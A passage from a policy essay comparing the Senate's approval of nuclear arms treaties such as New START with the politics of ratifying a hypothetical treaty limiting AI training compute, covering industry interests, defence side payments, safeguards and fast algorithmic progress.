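The nuclear treaties restricted things the government owned. Once the Senate had approved New START, the president could order the armed forces to remove warheads, although Congress still controlled the money. A compute limit would restrict private companies, so it would also need implementing legislation.

Private ownership also changes who can give a credible endorsement. In the model, the president and a few expert senators know whether a treaty is safe. With AI, developers hold much of that knowledge, and they can gain or lose billions of dollars depending on whether the treaty is judged safe. A hawkish senator who endorsed a treaty might only be repeating a company's claims. Independent tests by government evaluators would help, if senators trusted them.

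Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may not extend to subjects like trade, where many interest groups lobby Congress and more of them expect something in return. AI resembles trade in this respect. Voters may also matter more for an AI treaty than they did for New START. In a Pew poll just before the New START vote, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty, but a treaty that limited products they use every day would be harder to ignore.

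A president could still offer senators defence spending, but could not offer enough money to compensate the industry. The $85 billion for New START covered ten years, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest almost eight times as much in 2026 alone.

The kind of spending would matter as well. Obama could build new missiles and laboratories without exceeding the limit on deployed warheads, and Russia does not seem to have objected. But a president who offered the Pentagon a huge new cluster of AI chips would defeat a compute limit, and China would want one too. Ships, missile defence, protection against cyberattacks or better intelligence on Chinese data centres would conflict less with the treaty. They might appeal to a senator such as Roger Wicker, who wants a stronger military, but not to one who thinks AI itself will decide the next war.

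The 1963 safeguards would need changes for the same reason. The government could keep its own test sites ready in case Moscow broke the treaty. To keep the option of large training runs, it would have to ensure that companies kept suitable chips and engineers, perhaps by paying the companies. They could meanwhile earn money by running existing models on the chips, but engineers might leave if they were no longer allowed to train larger models.

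AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons do. New START took more than eight months to go from signature to a vote, and warheads were no more destructive by then. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Parshall gives, the same amount of computing could do about twice as much after a similar delay. An expert who judged the cap safe at signature might have to reconsider before the vote, and opponents could cite each new model as a reason for more hearings.

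Events can also make a treaty easier to approve. SALT II failed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made both Washington and Moscow more interested in a test ban. A serious AI accident during the Senate's debate could win votes for a treaty, while evidence of a secret Chinese training run would probably lose them.
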